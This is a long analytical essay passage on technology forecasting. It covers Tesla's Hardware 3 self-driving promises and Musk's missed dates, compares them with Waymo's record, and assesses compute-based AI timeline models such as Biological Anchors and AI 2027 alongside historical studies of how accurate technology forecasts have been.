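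The 2016 announcement was about Hardware 2. That computer turned out to be inadequate, so the claim was wrong, but Tesla could fix the problem by replacing the computer. It gave customers who had bought the Full Self-Driving package (FSD) a free Hardware 3 computer, according to Quartz. Tesla then made the same claim for Hardware 3 and sold FSD for as much as $15,000.

Musk first conceded in January 2025 that Tesla would have to replace Hardware 3 for people who had bought FSD. That October, the chief financial officer, Vaibhav Taneja, still told investors that "we have not completely given up on HW3". On 22 April 2026, Musk said on an earnings call that Hardware 3 "simply does not have the capability to achieve unsupervised FSD" because it had only one eighth of the memory bandwidth of Hardware 4. About 4 million cars would need new computers and cameras, although many of their owners had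 never paid for FSD.

Tesla has not said when or how it will upgrade its Hardware 3 cars. In April, Musk suggested building "microfactories" in large cities because service centres would be too slow, and Tesla offered a discounted trade-in. By July, he was talking about waiting for a newer computer, either an improved AI4 or AI5, but gave no date, method or cost, according to Electrek's *Tesla still has no real plan for Hardware 3 owners promised FSD* (2026). AI5 would go into Tesla's humanoid robots first. In October, Tesla skipped a shareholder's question about the upgrade but answered others with fewer votes, according to Lambert's *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (2026). At the shareholder meeting on 3 December, Musk agreed that owners could transfer FSD to a new car and get a discount, but he gave no terms.

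An upgrade is technically possible. In August 2026, the Polish hacker Mike Gapinski got a Hardware 4 computer running in a 2022 Model 3. Stumpf's *One Owner Just Did What Tesla Couldn't* reports that he could reuse the wiring but had to replace all the cameras. *HW3老车主体验满血FSD有戏了！民间大神手动把特斯拉HW3硬件升到HW4* (2026), from the Chinese site 新浪汽车, cites an analyst's estimate of $3,000–5,000 per car. At that price, upgrading all 4 million cars would cost $12–20 billion.

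### Why large networks need memory bandwidth

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a processor can read from its memory each second. A large neural network has too many parameters to keep on the processor, so the processor fetches them from separate memory chips every time it runs the network. A car has to run its network many times a second because the view from the cameras keeps changing.

新浪汽车 gives the memory bandwidth as 48 gigabytes per second for Hardware 3 and 384 for Hardware 4. If a network had 10 billion one-byte parameters and the computer read each one once per run, Hardware 3 could run it about five times a second and Hardware 4 about 38 times. At 100 kilometres per hour, a car would travel almost six metres between runs with Hardware 3 and about 70 centimetres with Hardware 4. A faster processor wouldn't help, because it would spend the extra time waiting for data.

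Hardware 3 can perform 144 trillion operations per second, according to techAU's *Tesla FSD v14 Lite for HW3 owners is rolling out now*. To keep its processor busy, it has to use each byte about 3,000 times after reading it from memory. The image-recognition networks common in the 2010s suited it because they applied the same small set of parameters to every part of a picture. That may be why the computer looked adequate in 2019.

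Engineers can shrink a network by storing each parameter less precisely, or they can train a small network to imitate a large one (distillation). Tesla used both methods for FSD v14 Lite, a version for Hardware 3 that it began releasing in June 2026. Less precise storage alone couldn't provide the eightfold reduction needed, because that would mean cutting each parameter from eight bits to one. FSD v14 Lite drives better than the old software, but the driver still has to supervise it.

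In December, Musk added that the difference between the two computers was "only supposed to be" threefold, and blamed a bug in a part of the chip that another company had designed, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026). A threefold difference would have given Hardware 3 a bandwidth of about 128 gigabytes per second. But the chip had the bug for all the years Tesla was selling it as sufficient, so Tesla either hadn't measured the bandwidth or didn't know how much it would need.

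### Why Tesla could not have known

Saying that a car's hardware is sufficient means that some program will fit on it and drive safely enough. Only such a program would be conclusive evidence, and Tesla didn't have one in 2016 or 2019. Musk has often argued that people drive with two eyes and a brain, so cameras and a neural network should be enough. This is a reasonable argument for the cameras, but it doesn't show that the car's computer is powerful enough, because nobody knows how much computing the brain uses to drive. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates of the computing needed to simulate a whole brain differed by a factor of 10 billion depending on the level of detail.

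Better algorithms usually reduce the computing needed for a task once a program can do it. Until then, developers tend to use any gain in efficiency to improve performance. Tesla's software grew as it improved, though the company might have expected it to shrink to fit the computer. Hardware 3 cars were stuck on version 12.6 from early 2025 while newer cars moved to version 14, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Stock Rises Premarket*.

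The failure of one computer should also make us less confident in its successor. Suppose engineers know only that safe driving requires between 1 and 1,000 units of bandwidth, and consider each tenfold range equally likely. A computer with 10 units has a one in three chance of being enough. If it fails, the requirement must be between 10 and 1,000. A new computer with eight times the bandwidth then has a 45% chance of being enough, down from 63% before the first one failed.

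Even with the software finished, Tesla would have needed a lot of driving to establish its safety claim. Tesla estimated in 2026 that human drivers would cause 9.1 injury collisions in 3.1 million miles on comparable journeys, or one every 340,000 miles, according to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026). At that rate, a developer would need about a million miles without causing an injury collision to be 95% confident that its system was safer than human drivers.

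Musk's admission doesn't prove that Hardware 3 could never drive a car, because someone may yet find a much smaller program that works. This makes little difference to the owners. Tesla could have sold them the same computer with a promise to replace it if necessary, and set aside money for the replacements.

### Musk's dates

Musk has repeatedly put dates on driving without supervision. These are his main forecasts:

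| Date and occasion | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016, call with reporters | Los Angeles to New York without human control by the end of 2017 | Missed |
| April 2017, TED | Owners can sleep in their cars in about two years | Missed |
| April 2019, investor event | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | None in 2020 |
| January 2022, earnings call | FSD safer than a human driver in 2022 | Still needed supervision |
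| October 2024, Cybercab launch | Unsupervised driving in customers' cars in Texas and California in 2025 | Missed |
| January 2025, earnings call | Paid rides without supervision in Austin in June 2025 | Began in June with safety monitors, and without them in January 2026 |
| 2025, start of the Austin service | 500 robotaxis by the end of 2025 | About 20 running unsupervised in June 2026 |
| December 2026, shareholder meeting | Unsupervised driving works worldwide in 2027 | Open |

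Every date Musk predicted that has since passed was too early. Most of these predictions are specific enough for other people to score, though Musk doesn't publish an annual scorecard, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks does for his own. The figures for the Austin fleet come from *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后* (刘, 2026), a report in a Chinese business newspaper.

The forecast for June 2025 came closest. It was made only five months ahead, and Tesla could choose how many cars to use and where. The service opened in June but ran for seven months with an employee in each car, so whether it was on time depends on what counts as ready.

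We can measure the slippage for customers' own cars in the same way as for HP's memristor. In April 2017, the expected wait was about 24 months. In October 2026, Elluswamy expected a wait of about seven months, until the second quarter of 2027. The wait had shortened by 17 months in nine and a half years, and at that rate the remaining seven months would take almost four years. That is probably too pessimistic, because Tesla now has cars on the road with nobody at the wheel. Tesla is also promising less than before. According to *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026), owners would add their cars to Tesla's managed fleet, and the cars would drive unsupervised only where that fleet already operates.

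### Waymo's record

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, also missed its dates. In September 2012, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. Waymo started a taxi service near Phoenix in December 2018, but most of its cars still had a safety driver. It didn't open driverless rides to the general public there until October 2020, about three years after Brin's date. In March 2018, Waymo announced that it would add up to 20,000 Jaguar cars to its service over two years, enough for a million trips a day. By March 2026, it was providing 500,000 paid rides a week with about 3,000 cars, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*. That is about 71,000 rides a day, or 7% of the million trips.

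Waymo has nevertheless reached the product stage. Its weekly rides rose tenfold between May 2024 and March 2026, doubling about every seven months. In September 2026 it opened in three more cities, bringing the total to 14 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). That month it completed a record 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone, although its cars now carry no passenger for nearly half the miles they drive there (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Robotaxis are still far from wide use. Uber provided about 13.5 billion trips in 2025, more than 500 times as many as Waymo would provide in a year at 500,000 a week.

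Waymo's cars use cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Lidar makes the cars more expensive, but many experts think cameras alone are not reliable enough in poor visibility, according to *Tesla*, an article in the Austrian magazine *trend*. Waymo runs its own cars instead of selling them to drivers, so it never had to promise millions of customers that the hardware in their cars would be enough, and it can put new equipment into its next vehicles when the software needs it. It is now doing this with its sixth generation of equipment, which it introduced in a new van called the Ojai.

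### Tesla's robotaxis in late 2026

Tesla's service grew rapidly in the second half of 2026. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reported that Tesla's cars had driven 380,000 miles without supervision by July. By 18 October they had driven 3.1 million. *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) put the fleet at more than 1,300 vehicles in early December. The fleet included the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals. A forecaster who extrapolated in June from Tesla's 20 unsupervised cars and its progress over the previous year would have badly underestimated the December fleet.

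Tesla's Robotaxi service area in Austin reached 690 square miles on 2 December. Teslarati's *Tesla expands Austin Robotaxi geofence to include major suburbs* (2026) puts this at 4.6 times the size of Waymo's area there. The same day, Tesla claimed a total of 10 million autonomous miles, but didn't say whether this included supervised driving. Waymo had passed 200 million by August.

Tesla's safety report for the 3.1 million miles lists no injuries in collisions where a robotaxi made the first contact. Tesla estimates that human drivers would be expected to cause 9.1 injury collisions on the same roads, in which case their chance of causing none would be only about 1 in 9,000. This is good evidence if the comparison is fair, but the estimate is Tesla's own, and its cars kept to low-speed routes and mostly stayed off highways. The report also lists no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists,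 but this is much weaker evidence. Tesla expected human drivers to have only 0.52 of these collisions, so they would have a 59% chance of having none.

These robotaxis use cameras without lidar, as Musk had always said they could, so his choice of sensors looks better than his claims about the computers. But Gapinski's conversion needed new cameras, and 新浪汽车 reports that Hardware 4's cameras have about four times the resolution of Hardware 3's. The cameras have also had little testing in difficult conditions so far, with only 113,000 of the 3.1 million miles driven in the rain.

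Supervised driving has made more progress. Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD in North America on 21 November, and it had 1.7 million paying FSD customers by December. Tesla says version 15 improved the handling of critical safety situations 25-fold, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉2026年股东大会* (2026), but drivers still have to watch the road. In China, where the system received partial approval in December, they must also keep their hands on the wheel.

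Musk's forecast for 2027 covers the whole world, though he acknowledged that governments might limit where people can use the system, according to MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* (2026). He also said Tesla would sell "a few" Cybercabs to the public in December. Levin reported in *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says* that the software that would let owners rescue a stuck car was still a week or two from being finished.

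In November, Musk said that trials of customer-owned robotaxis might begin in December. Cars with Hardware 4 may still lack necessary equipment. Tesla's own robotaxis can have extra cameras or cleaning systems, and Teslarati's *Tesla may test customer-owned Robotaxis as early as next month, Musk says* (2026) notes that such differences may limit which customers' cars can join.

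## Dates for human-level AI calculated from computing trends

Tesla sold cars with a fixed computer before anyone knew how much computing the job required. Several forecasters of human-level AI have worked in the opposite order, first estimating how much computing it needs and then calculating when someone could afford that much. If the system needs G times more computing than is available today, and the available amount grows by a factor of g each year, the wait in years is

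t = log G ÷ log g

For a gap of 1,000 and an amount that doubles every year, this gives 3 ÷ 0.301, or ten years.

If the gap is ten times larger than the forecaster thought, the date moves back 3.3 years in this example, whatever the size of the original estimate. An error in the growth rate instead changes the wait in proportion to its length. At 1.5 times a year rather than 2, the gap in this example takes 17 years to close instead of 10, and a gap of a million takes 34 years instead of 20.

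### How errors grow with lead time

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested how well past trends predict future costs. They collected yearly cost data on 66 products, from transistors and solar panels to chemicals and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs were clearly falling. For each product, they pretended to be in some past year, measured the trend over the previous five yearly changes, extended it by up to 20 years, and compared each forecast with the real cost.

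In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes by a constant amount each year plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. Suppose a forecaster measures the trend from m yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead. The expected squared error, in units of the variance of one year's shock, is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The first τ comes from new shocks, which would cause errors even if the forecaster knew the trend perfectly. The τ²/m term comes from measuring the trend slightly wrong, an error that grows every year but is smaller when the record is long. The fraction at the front corrects for also having to estimate the size of the shocks, and matters only for short records.

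Dividing the error in the logarithm of the cost by the yearly rate of improvement gives the approximate error in the date. Farmer and Lafond found that products that improve faster also have larger shocks, so the error in years is similar whether a product improves quickly or slowly. The table applies their average relationship to a product whose cost falls by about 39% a year, the rate they measured for transistors.

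| Yearly changes in the record | Typical error, 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 years | 6.2 years | 11.3 years |
| 20 | 2.1 years | 3.3 years | 5.4 years |
| 40 | 1.9 years | 2.9 years | 4.5 years |

A 20-year forecast based on a short record is typically wrong by more than 10 years. The real errors are probably somewhat larger than these estimates, because good years tend to follow good years. Farmer and Lafond added this effect to the formula and found that it could increase the error of a long forecast by up to about 40%.

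Forecasters sometimes instead use Wright's law, which predicts cost from the total number of units produced. This gives little independent confirmation, because *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that the two methods' forecasts usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts.

These results are the best case for extrapolation. The products already existed and had measurable costs, and Farmer and Lafond had left out the 13 products that showed no clear improvement, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the start of a trend doesn't know whether a technology will show clear improvement. The formula also doesn't test whether the threshold is in the right place, which is the harder problem for human-level AI.

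### Moravec and Kurzweil: forecasts from hardware alone

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, used the brain's computing power as the threshold. In his 1998 article *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?*, he started from the retina, the part of the nervous system that he thought engineers understood best. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions per second. The brain is roughly 100,000 times larger, which gives 10^14 instructions per second. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he had put the figure at 10^13.

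The inventor Ray Kurzweil set a threshold of 10^16 calculations per second in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), then extended the trend of falling computing prices until it reached that threshold.

| Forecast | Operations per second | Promised machine | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $10 million supercomputer before 2010 | Virginia Tech built one for about $5 million in 2003 |
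| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $1,000 personal computer by 2030 | A $700 graphics card reached this speed in 2017 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | Cheap machines in the 2020s | A $2,000 graphics card reached it in 2025 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | $1,000 computer around 2020 | $1,000 bought less than 1% of this in 2020 |

Moravec's hardware forecasts were good. The dates he gave in 1988 were seven and thirteen years too late. The comparison makes his forecasts look slightly better than they were, because a graphics card reaches its full speed only when it can do thousands of similar calculations at once. Kurzweil's hardware date was too early. His threshold was 100 times higher than Moravec's, and he expected prices to fall faster than they did.

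AI abilities developed on a different schedule from hardware. When the Virginia Tech machine passed Moravec's threshold in 2003, and even in 2010, no program could hold a sensible conversation or reliably name the objects in a photograph. This did not contradict Moravec's forecast that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years of 1988, which remains open until 2038. Kurzweil forecast that a computer would pass for a human in conversation by 2029. That forecast is also open, and it looks far more plausible now than when he published it, even though the hardware forecast it relied on failed.

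One reason for the delay is that Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the computing needed to run a mind, but not to train one. The two amounts are very different for the language model GPT-3. Producing one word fragment takes about 350 billion operations, so a machine with Moravec's 10^14 operations per second could produce nearly 300 fragments a second if its memory were fast enough. Training GPT-3 would have taken the same machine almost a century.

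The brain estimates were also very uncertain. Moravec's figures are lower than the 10^15 operations per second required by the least detailed of Sandberg and Bostrom's brain models. A forecaster who correctly predicts the price of computing for thirty years can still be wrong about how much computing human-level AI requires.

### How Biological Anchors works

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, published a model that added training. Its target was "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The model is usually called Biological Anchors because it bases the requirement on quantities from biology. As *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* explains, it estimates the probability that the necessary computing will be attainable in each year. *Biological Anchors*, an explanation from 2022 by the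 blogger Scott Alexander, goes through the method in order. With the values Cotra used, the main steps are:

1. Estimate how many operations the brain performs each second. Cotra's central figure was about 10^15.
2. Estimate how many operations it would take to train a comparable AI with the algorithms of 2020. The result is a wide range of possible requirements, with a probability for each.
3. Reduce the requirement over time as algorithms improve. Cotra assumed that it would halve every two to three years.
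4. Estimate the price of computing, which she expected to halve about every two and a half years at first.
5. Estimate how much a developer would spend on one training run. She assumed $1 billion in 2025, then a doubling every two years, up to a limit of 1% of the output of the largest economy.
6. Divide the spending by the price to get the affordable computing in each year. The probability for that year is the share of the range in step 2 that this amount would cover.

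Step 2 is the most speculative. One anchor is the computing a brain does while a person grows up. At 10^15 operations a second, a brain would do about 10^24 operations in 30 years (about a billion seconds). That is about three times the computing used to train GPT-3. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations. If the lifetime anchor were right, human-level AI would have been affordable by the time OpenAI trained GPT-4.

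Other anchors assume that an AI learns much less efficiently than a child. They take the number of operations per second in a neural network about as powerful as the brain, then multiply it by the length of each attempt at a task and the number of attempts the network needs. A one-second attempt takes 10^15 operations, and a day-long attempt takes almost 10^20, so an AI that has to learn from long projects needs far more computing to train than one that learns from quick tasks. The highest anchor adds up the computing done by the nervous systems of all animals throughout evolution, in case developers have to repeat evolution's whole search.

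Cotra combined the anchors into a weighted average and got a median date in the early 2050s. In 2022, she moved her own estimate to 2040. Both dates are for when someone could afford to train the system. A demonstration could happen then at the earliest, and a product and wide use would come later.

She published her spreadsheet and said which parts she trusted least. "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends," she wrote, adding that she had spent less time on this input than on the other three. Alexander quotes the passage in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), his later assessment of the model.

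### Which input was wrong

It is too early to check the 2050s date, but in 2025 John Crox published a comparison of the yearly growth rates behind it with Epoch AI's measurements, which Alexander draws on. The important quantity is effective compute, the amount of computing used multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Cotra's model implied that effective compute would grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it actually grew by a factor of about 10.7 a year.

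That 10.7 is the product of a factor of 3.6 from more computing and 3.0 from better algorithms. The expected factor, 3.6, was the product of about 2.8 from computing and 1.3 from algorithms. The formula uses the logarithm of growth, and on that scale underestimating algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the error.

Suppose the gap in 2020 was a factor of 10^12, or twelve powers of ten. Correcting one input at a time gives these waits:

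| Inputs | Growth in effective compute per year | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| As expected in 2020 | 3.6 times | 22 |
| Computing corrected | 4.7 times | 18 |
| Algorithms corrected | 8.3 times | 13 |
| Both corrected | 10.7 times | 12 |

The first row would end in 2042, about a decade before Cotra's median. Her growth rates changed over time, partly because spending eventually reached its limit, so the formula only approximates her model.

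Alexander considers her forecasts of spending and chip prices impressively close, because she anticipated the enormous data centres that companies have since built. She left out a smaller source of growth, the increasing length of training runs.

Cotra's figure for algorithms came mainly from one paper, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They measured how much computing it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. By 2019, the best program needed 44 times less computing, which means the requirement halved about every 16 months, or fell by a factor of 1.7 a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI. She reasoned that researchers improve quickly on a narrow test they can aim at directly, and that nobody could aim directly at transformative AI because it didn't exist. Her adjustment caused almost a third of the error in algorithms, and the choice of test caused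 the rest. Alexander cites later research showing that measured progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, so researchers had already made most of the easy improvements.

The rate of algorithmic progress is still uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates for language models, which range from just under threefold to about fourfold improvement a year. Although the estimates are similar, one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and another is based on the falling prices of openly available models, so it measures something different from training efficiency.

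Other forecasters' inputs made Cotra's model worse. In the summer of 2022, participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast several of the inputs she had used. Their answers move the model's median date from about 2050 to about 2090, mostly because they expected spending to grow very slowly. Training GPT-4 in 2022 cost about $50 million by Epoch AI's estimate, already more than their median forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024. They answered before ChatGPT was released, though, and had no reliable information about GPT-4.

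### Davidson's version and the missing half of the correction

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model by adding a feedback loop in which AI systems help with AI research, which produces better AI systems. His main new input was the "effective FLOP gap", the ratio between the effective compute needed to automate all cognitive tasks and the amount needed to automate the easiest 20%, weighted by economic value. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. A larger gap means a longer transition between these two levels of automation. According to *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Davidson expected the transition to take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year.

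The feedback loop moved the median from 2053 to 2043. The change is no larger because AI systems speed up research substantially only after they can do much of it, and by then most of the wait is over.

Alexander reports that Crox got 2030 when he ran Davidson's model with Epoch AI's numbers, and presents this as evidence that faulty growth rates, mainly for algorithms, explain the error. Crox's own breakdown supports only part of this. He started from the online version of the model, which gave about 2040, and made two changes:

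| Change to the model | Date for full automation |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Faster growth in effective compute | Late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |
| Both, averaged over Crox's fast, central and slow scenarios | 2030 |

Crox's second change was to lower the requirement for full automation from 10^36 operations to 2 × 10^32. This followed from Davidson's assumptions and Crox's estimate that the AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, a figure Crox conceded was hard to support with data. Growth rates therefore accounted for only about half of the correction, and the rest came from this new guess about the threshold. The error in growth was also larger than Alexander's figures suggest if it is measured against the online model's settings, which put growth at 2.5 times a year when the observed rate was about 12.

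### Was the method sound?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety, rejected the method in a 2021 essay. He argued that the amount of computing a machine needs can't be inferred from the amount in a brain if the two are designed differently. He also expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant. In Alexander's summary, engineers could not have built an airplane in 1900 at any price but could in 1920, and no curve of gradually improving efficiency would have captured the change. Yudkowsky thought that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. This follows the rule for alternative designs, that AI arrives when the earliest one is ready, and it was a good reason to expect AI sooner than Cotra did.

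Yudkowsky also argued that earlier forecasters who compared computers with brains, including Moravec, had a poor record of predicting dates. He cited "Platt's Law", a joke that forecasts always put human-level AI thirty years away, as Cotra's did. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* answers that the comparison with past forecasts does little to undermine Cotra's report, which was meant to inform people's estimates rather than settle them. Moravec's record supports this reply more than it supports Yudkowsky's argument, because Moravec's 1998 article correctly forecast cheap hardware in the 2020s.

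Alexander thinks Cotra had a good model with one very bad input. Progress since 2020 has come largely from more computing, as she assumed, and has been smooth enough to measure. He sees no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky described, but Yudkowsky's conclusion that the date would be earlier than 2050 now looks right to him.

Some critics reply that a new paradigm did arrive, with models that do extra computing while they work on an answer. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 5 × 10^25 operations to train, only two and a half times as many as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used roughly 100 times as many as the one before. If so, much of the recent improvement came from a source that Cotra's model didn't include. Others answer that this method soon becomes more expensive than hiring people, so it brought one large gain without changing the long-run trend. The two sides disagree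 partly about what counts as a paradigm. In either case, a model that counts only training omits the computing used to answer each question, which users now pay for.

More than 90% of the computing in the evolution anchor comes from nematodes, tiny worms that exist in enormous numbers. A critic of the model argues that worms' nervous systems have no bearing on how human intelligence arose, and that including them shows the estimates were no longer grounded in reality. Alexander says this hardly matters because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so removing them barely changes the result. But the date then depends on the middle anchors, and the evidence for those is mostly that they seem reasonable.

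By the formula, the differences between anchors matter quite a lot, although he also says that they matter little compared with growth on a scale of twelve powers of ten. At the expected growth rate, each factor of ten in the requirement moves the date by 1.8 years, so Crox's reduction from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 makes it almost seven years earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, wrote that he got a median of about 2030 by changing only one of Cotra's inputs, the training requirement. The blogger Nostalgebraist had earlier made the related criticism that an apparently complicated model can depend on one or two numbers that nobody has studied carefully.

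Some readers suspect that Cotra started from her conclusion, and that if she had assumed faster algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else to keep a respectable date. There is no direct evidence for this, and she made it easy for others to change her inputs, but the model depends on so many judgments that the possibility can't be ruled out.

The main weakness of Alexander's defence is that he counts the corrected date of 2030 as a success because it matches what people in the field now expect, and those expectations could be wrong too. The growth rates have been tested against measurements, but the requirement can be tested only once someone builds the system. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that models based on computing now centre on the 2030s. They also find that the field lacks independent validation of its influential models and has too few resolved forecasts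 to test calibration. Their RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, was drafted mainly by language models and checked by researchers.

Whichever side is right, Cotra's forecast would have been better if it had accounted for more uncertainty. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that she used single values for the price of computing and the rate of algorithmic progress when she should have used ranges. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that forecasters now consider most likely. If algorithms might improve by a factor of 1.3 to 3 each year, the waits in the table above range from 13 to 22 years, even if the threshold is known exactly.

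### AI 2027 and its first grades

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a group led by Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. Alexander helped write it, so he has some stake in the debate over earlier and later dates. The scenario included specific figures for computing, company revenue and AI performance, so the group could start grading its predictions within a year.

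Early in 2026, the group found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. It compared the change in each quantity with the change predicted in the scenario, and averaged the results within categories first because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

In the scenario, automation of AI research began at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would begin after 32 months, in about December 2027. The group expected growth in computing and staff to slow, so it moved the start to mid-2028 and superintelligence to mid-2030.

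The written predictions are harder to score. The group judged most of them to be on schedule, including its description of AI agents as impressive but unreliable. It had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the actual lead was two months at most.

A second grading later in 2026 put the pace at 70–90%. This doesn't show that progress sped up, because the group had dropped some older predictions and changed how it measured others. The group thought the scenario's section on coding in early 2026 was very accurate, but the section on mid-2026 was much less accurate. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and the leading American companies were less secure than the scenario said. The group is grading its own scenario, but it published the individual scores for the first round, and its admission that the scenario moved too fast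 is some evidence of good faith.

Its current forecasts focus on the "Automated Coder", an AI so good that a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for code. The simplest version of the model uses the same gap formula. It takes programmers' speed with AI as a multiple of their speed without it, subtracts one to get the gain, and assumes that the gain keeps doubling. Kokotajlo estimates that programmers now work 2 times as fast with AI, that the gain doubles every five months, and that the threshold for the Automated Coder is 20 times. The gain must rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from mid-2026, giving a date of spring 2028.

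The starting point is much less certain than this suggests:

| Present speed with AI | Where the figure comes from | Months until 20 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 times | Low end of a study by METR, which tests AI systems | 45 |
| 2 times | Kokotajlo's estimate | 21 |
| 4 times | Survey of Anthropic's staff, April 2026 | 13 |

METR thought its figure was too low, because programmers who found AI most useful were less willing to take part in a study where they might have to work without it. Anthropic's employees have reasons to overestimate. The same formula gives dates almost three years apart for these two measurements.

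The group also tried anchoring the forecast to company revenue and to the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and he became somewhat more confident. However, he chose the parameters for all three, which weakens the agreement as evidence. The group acknowledged that its members might have unconsciously confirmed what they already believed.

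All these forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically possible, so a government limit or a voluntary pause would delay the real dates. Brendan Halstead, another member of the group, used his version of the model and got a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and almost 90% by January 2035. He thought this was overconfident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

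## How accurate technology forecasts have been in large samples

Most of the forecasts discussed so far are single dates, and many are well known because of how they turned out. Several researchers have avoided this selection bias by collecting dozens, hundreds or thousands of old forecasts and counting how many came true. The success rates they report for long-range forecasts range from 14% to 76%. Much of that difference comes from what each study counted as correct.

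### Predictions made between 1890 and 1967

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions that Americans made in those fifty years with what happened later. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. This standard is generous because it gives credit for predictions that were still only partly fulfilled at least 36 years after they were made.

Wise found that general technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and that expertise in the particular subject made no difference. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) reported a similar result for predictions about AI. In Wise's sample, predictions of no change did about as well as predictions of change. People were significantly worse at predicting the effects of a technology than at predicting the technology itself. The Fifth Generation planners made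 the same kind of error. Their predictions came much closer for their parallel machine than for its benefits to farming and the care of the elderly.

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published a list of 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" in the last third of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked a panel of technologists and futurists to judge the list. The panel rated fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, which required the innovation to have occurred in the twentieth century. Open Philanthropy later reviewed the book containing the list and thought Albright's method reasonable enough that repeating the work would add little.

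Albright also sorted the innovations into nine fields, including aerospace, health, materials and defence. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. He suggested that this was because computing in 1967 already had steady trends of rising capability and falling cost that forecasters could extend. If "very likely" means a chance of around 80%, Kahn and Wiener were well calibrated about computing and much too confident about the other fields.

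### The studies for the US Defense Department

The largest count of how many technology forecasts proved accurate began when the US Department of Defense wanted a baseline for comparing new forecasting methods. It hired the Tauri Group, a consultancy that later became part of Bryce Space and Technology. The consultants first checked about 300 forecasts. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) reports the results.

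A second project in 2012, led by Carie Mullins, one of the paper's authors, enlarged the sample. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), analysts took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, judged 2,092 specific enough to assess, and determined what had happened for 1,055.

The consultants counted a forecast as successful if the event happened no more than 30% of the lead time before or after the predicted year. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. For a two-year forecast, the margin was about seven months each way. By this rule, about 38–39% of the forecasts in the first study with lead times of up to ten years succeeded, compared with 14% of those with longer lead times.

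The drop in the success rate for long forecasts is larger than it looks, because the rule allows them a wider margin of error. By Farmer and Lafond's formula, errors in extrapolated costs grow no faster than the lead time, so a margin that grows in proportion to the lead time should keep the success rate from falling. A likely explanation is that many of the events predicted in the long forecasts never happened, so those forecasts would fail with any margin.

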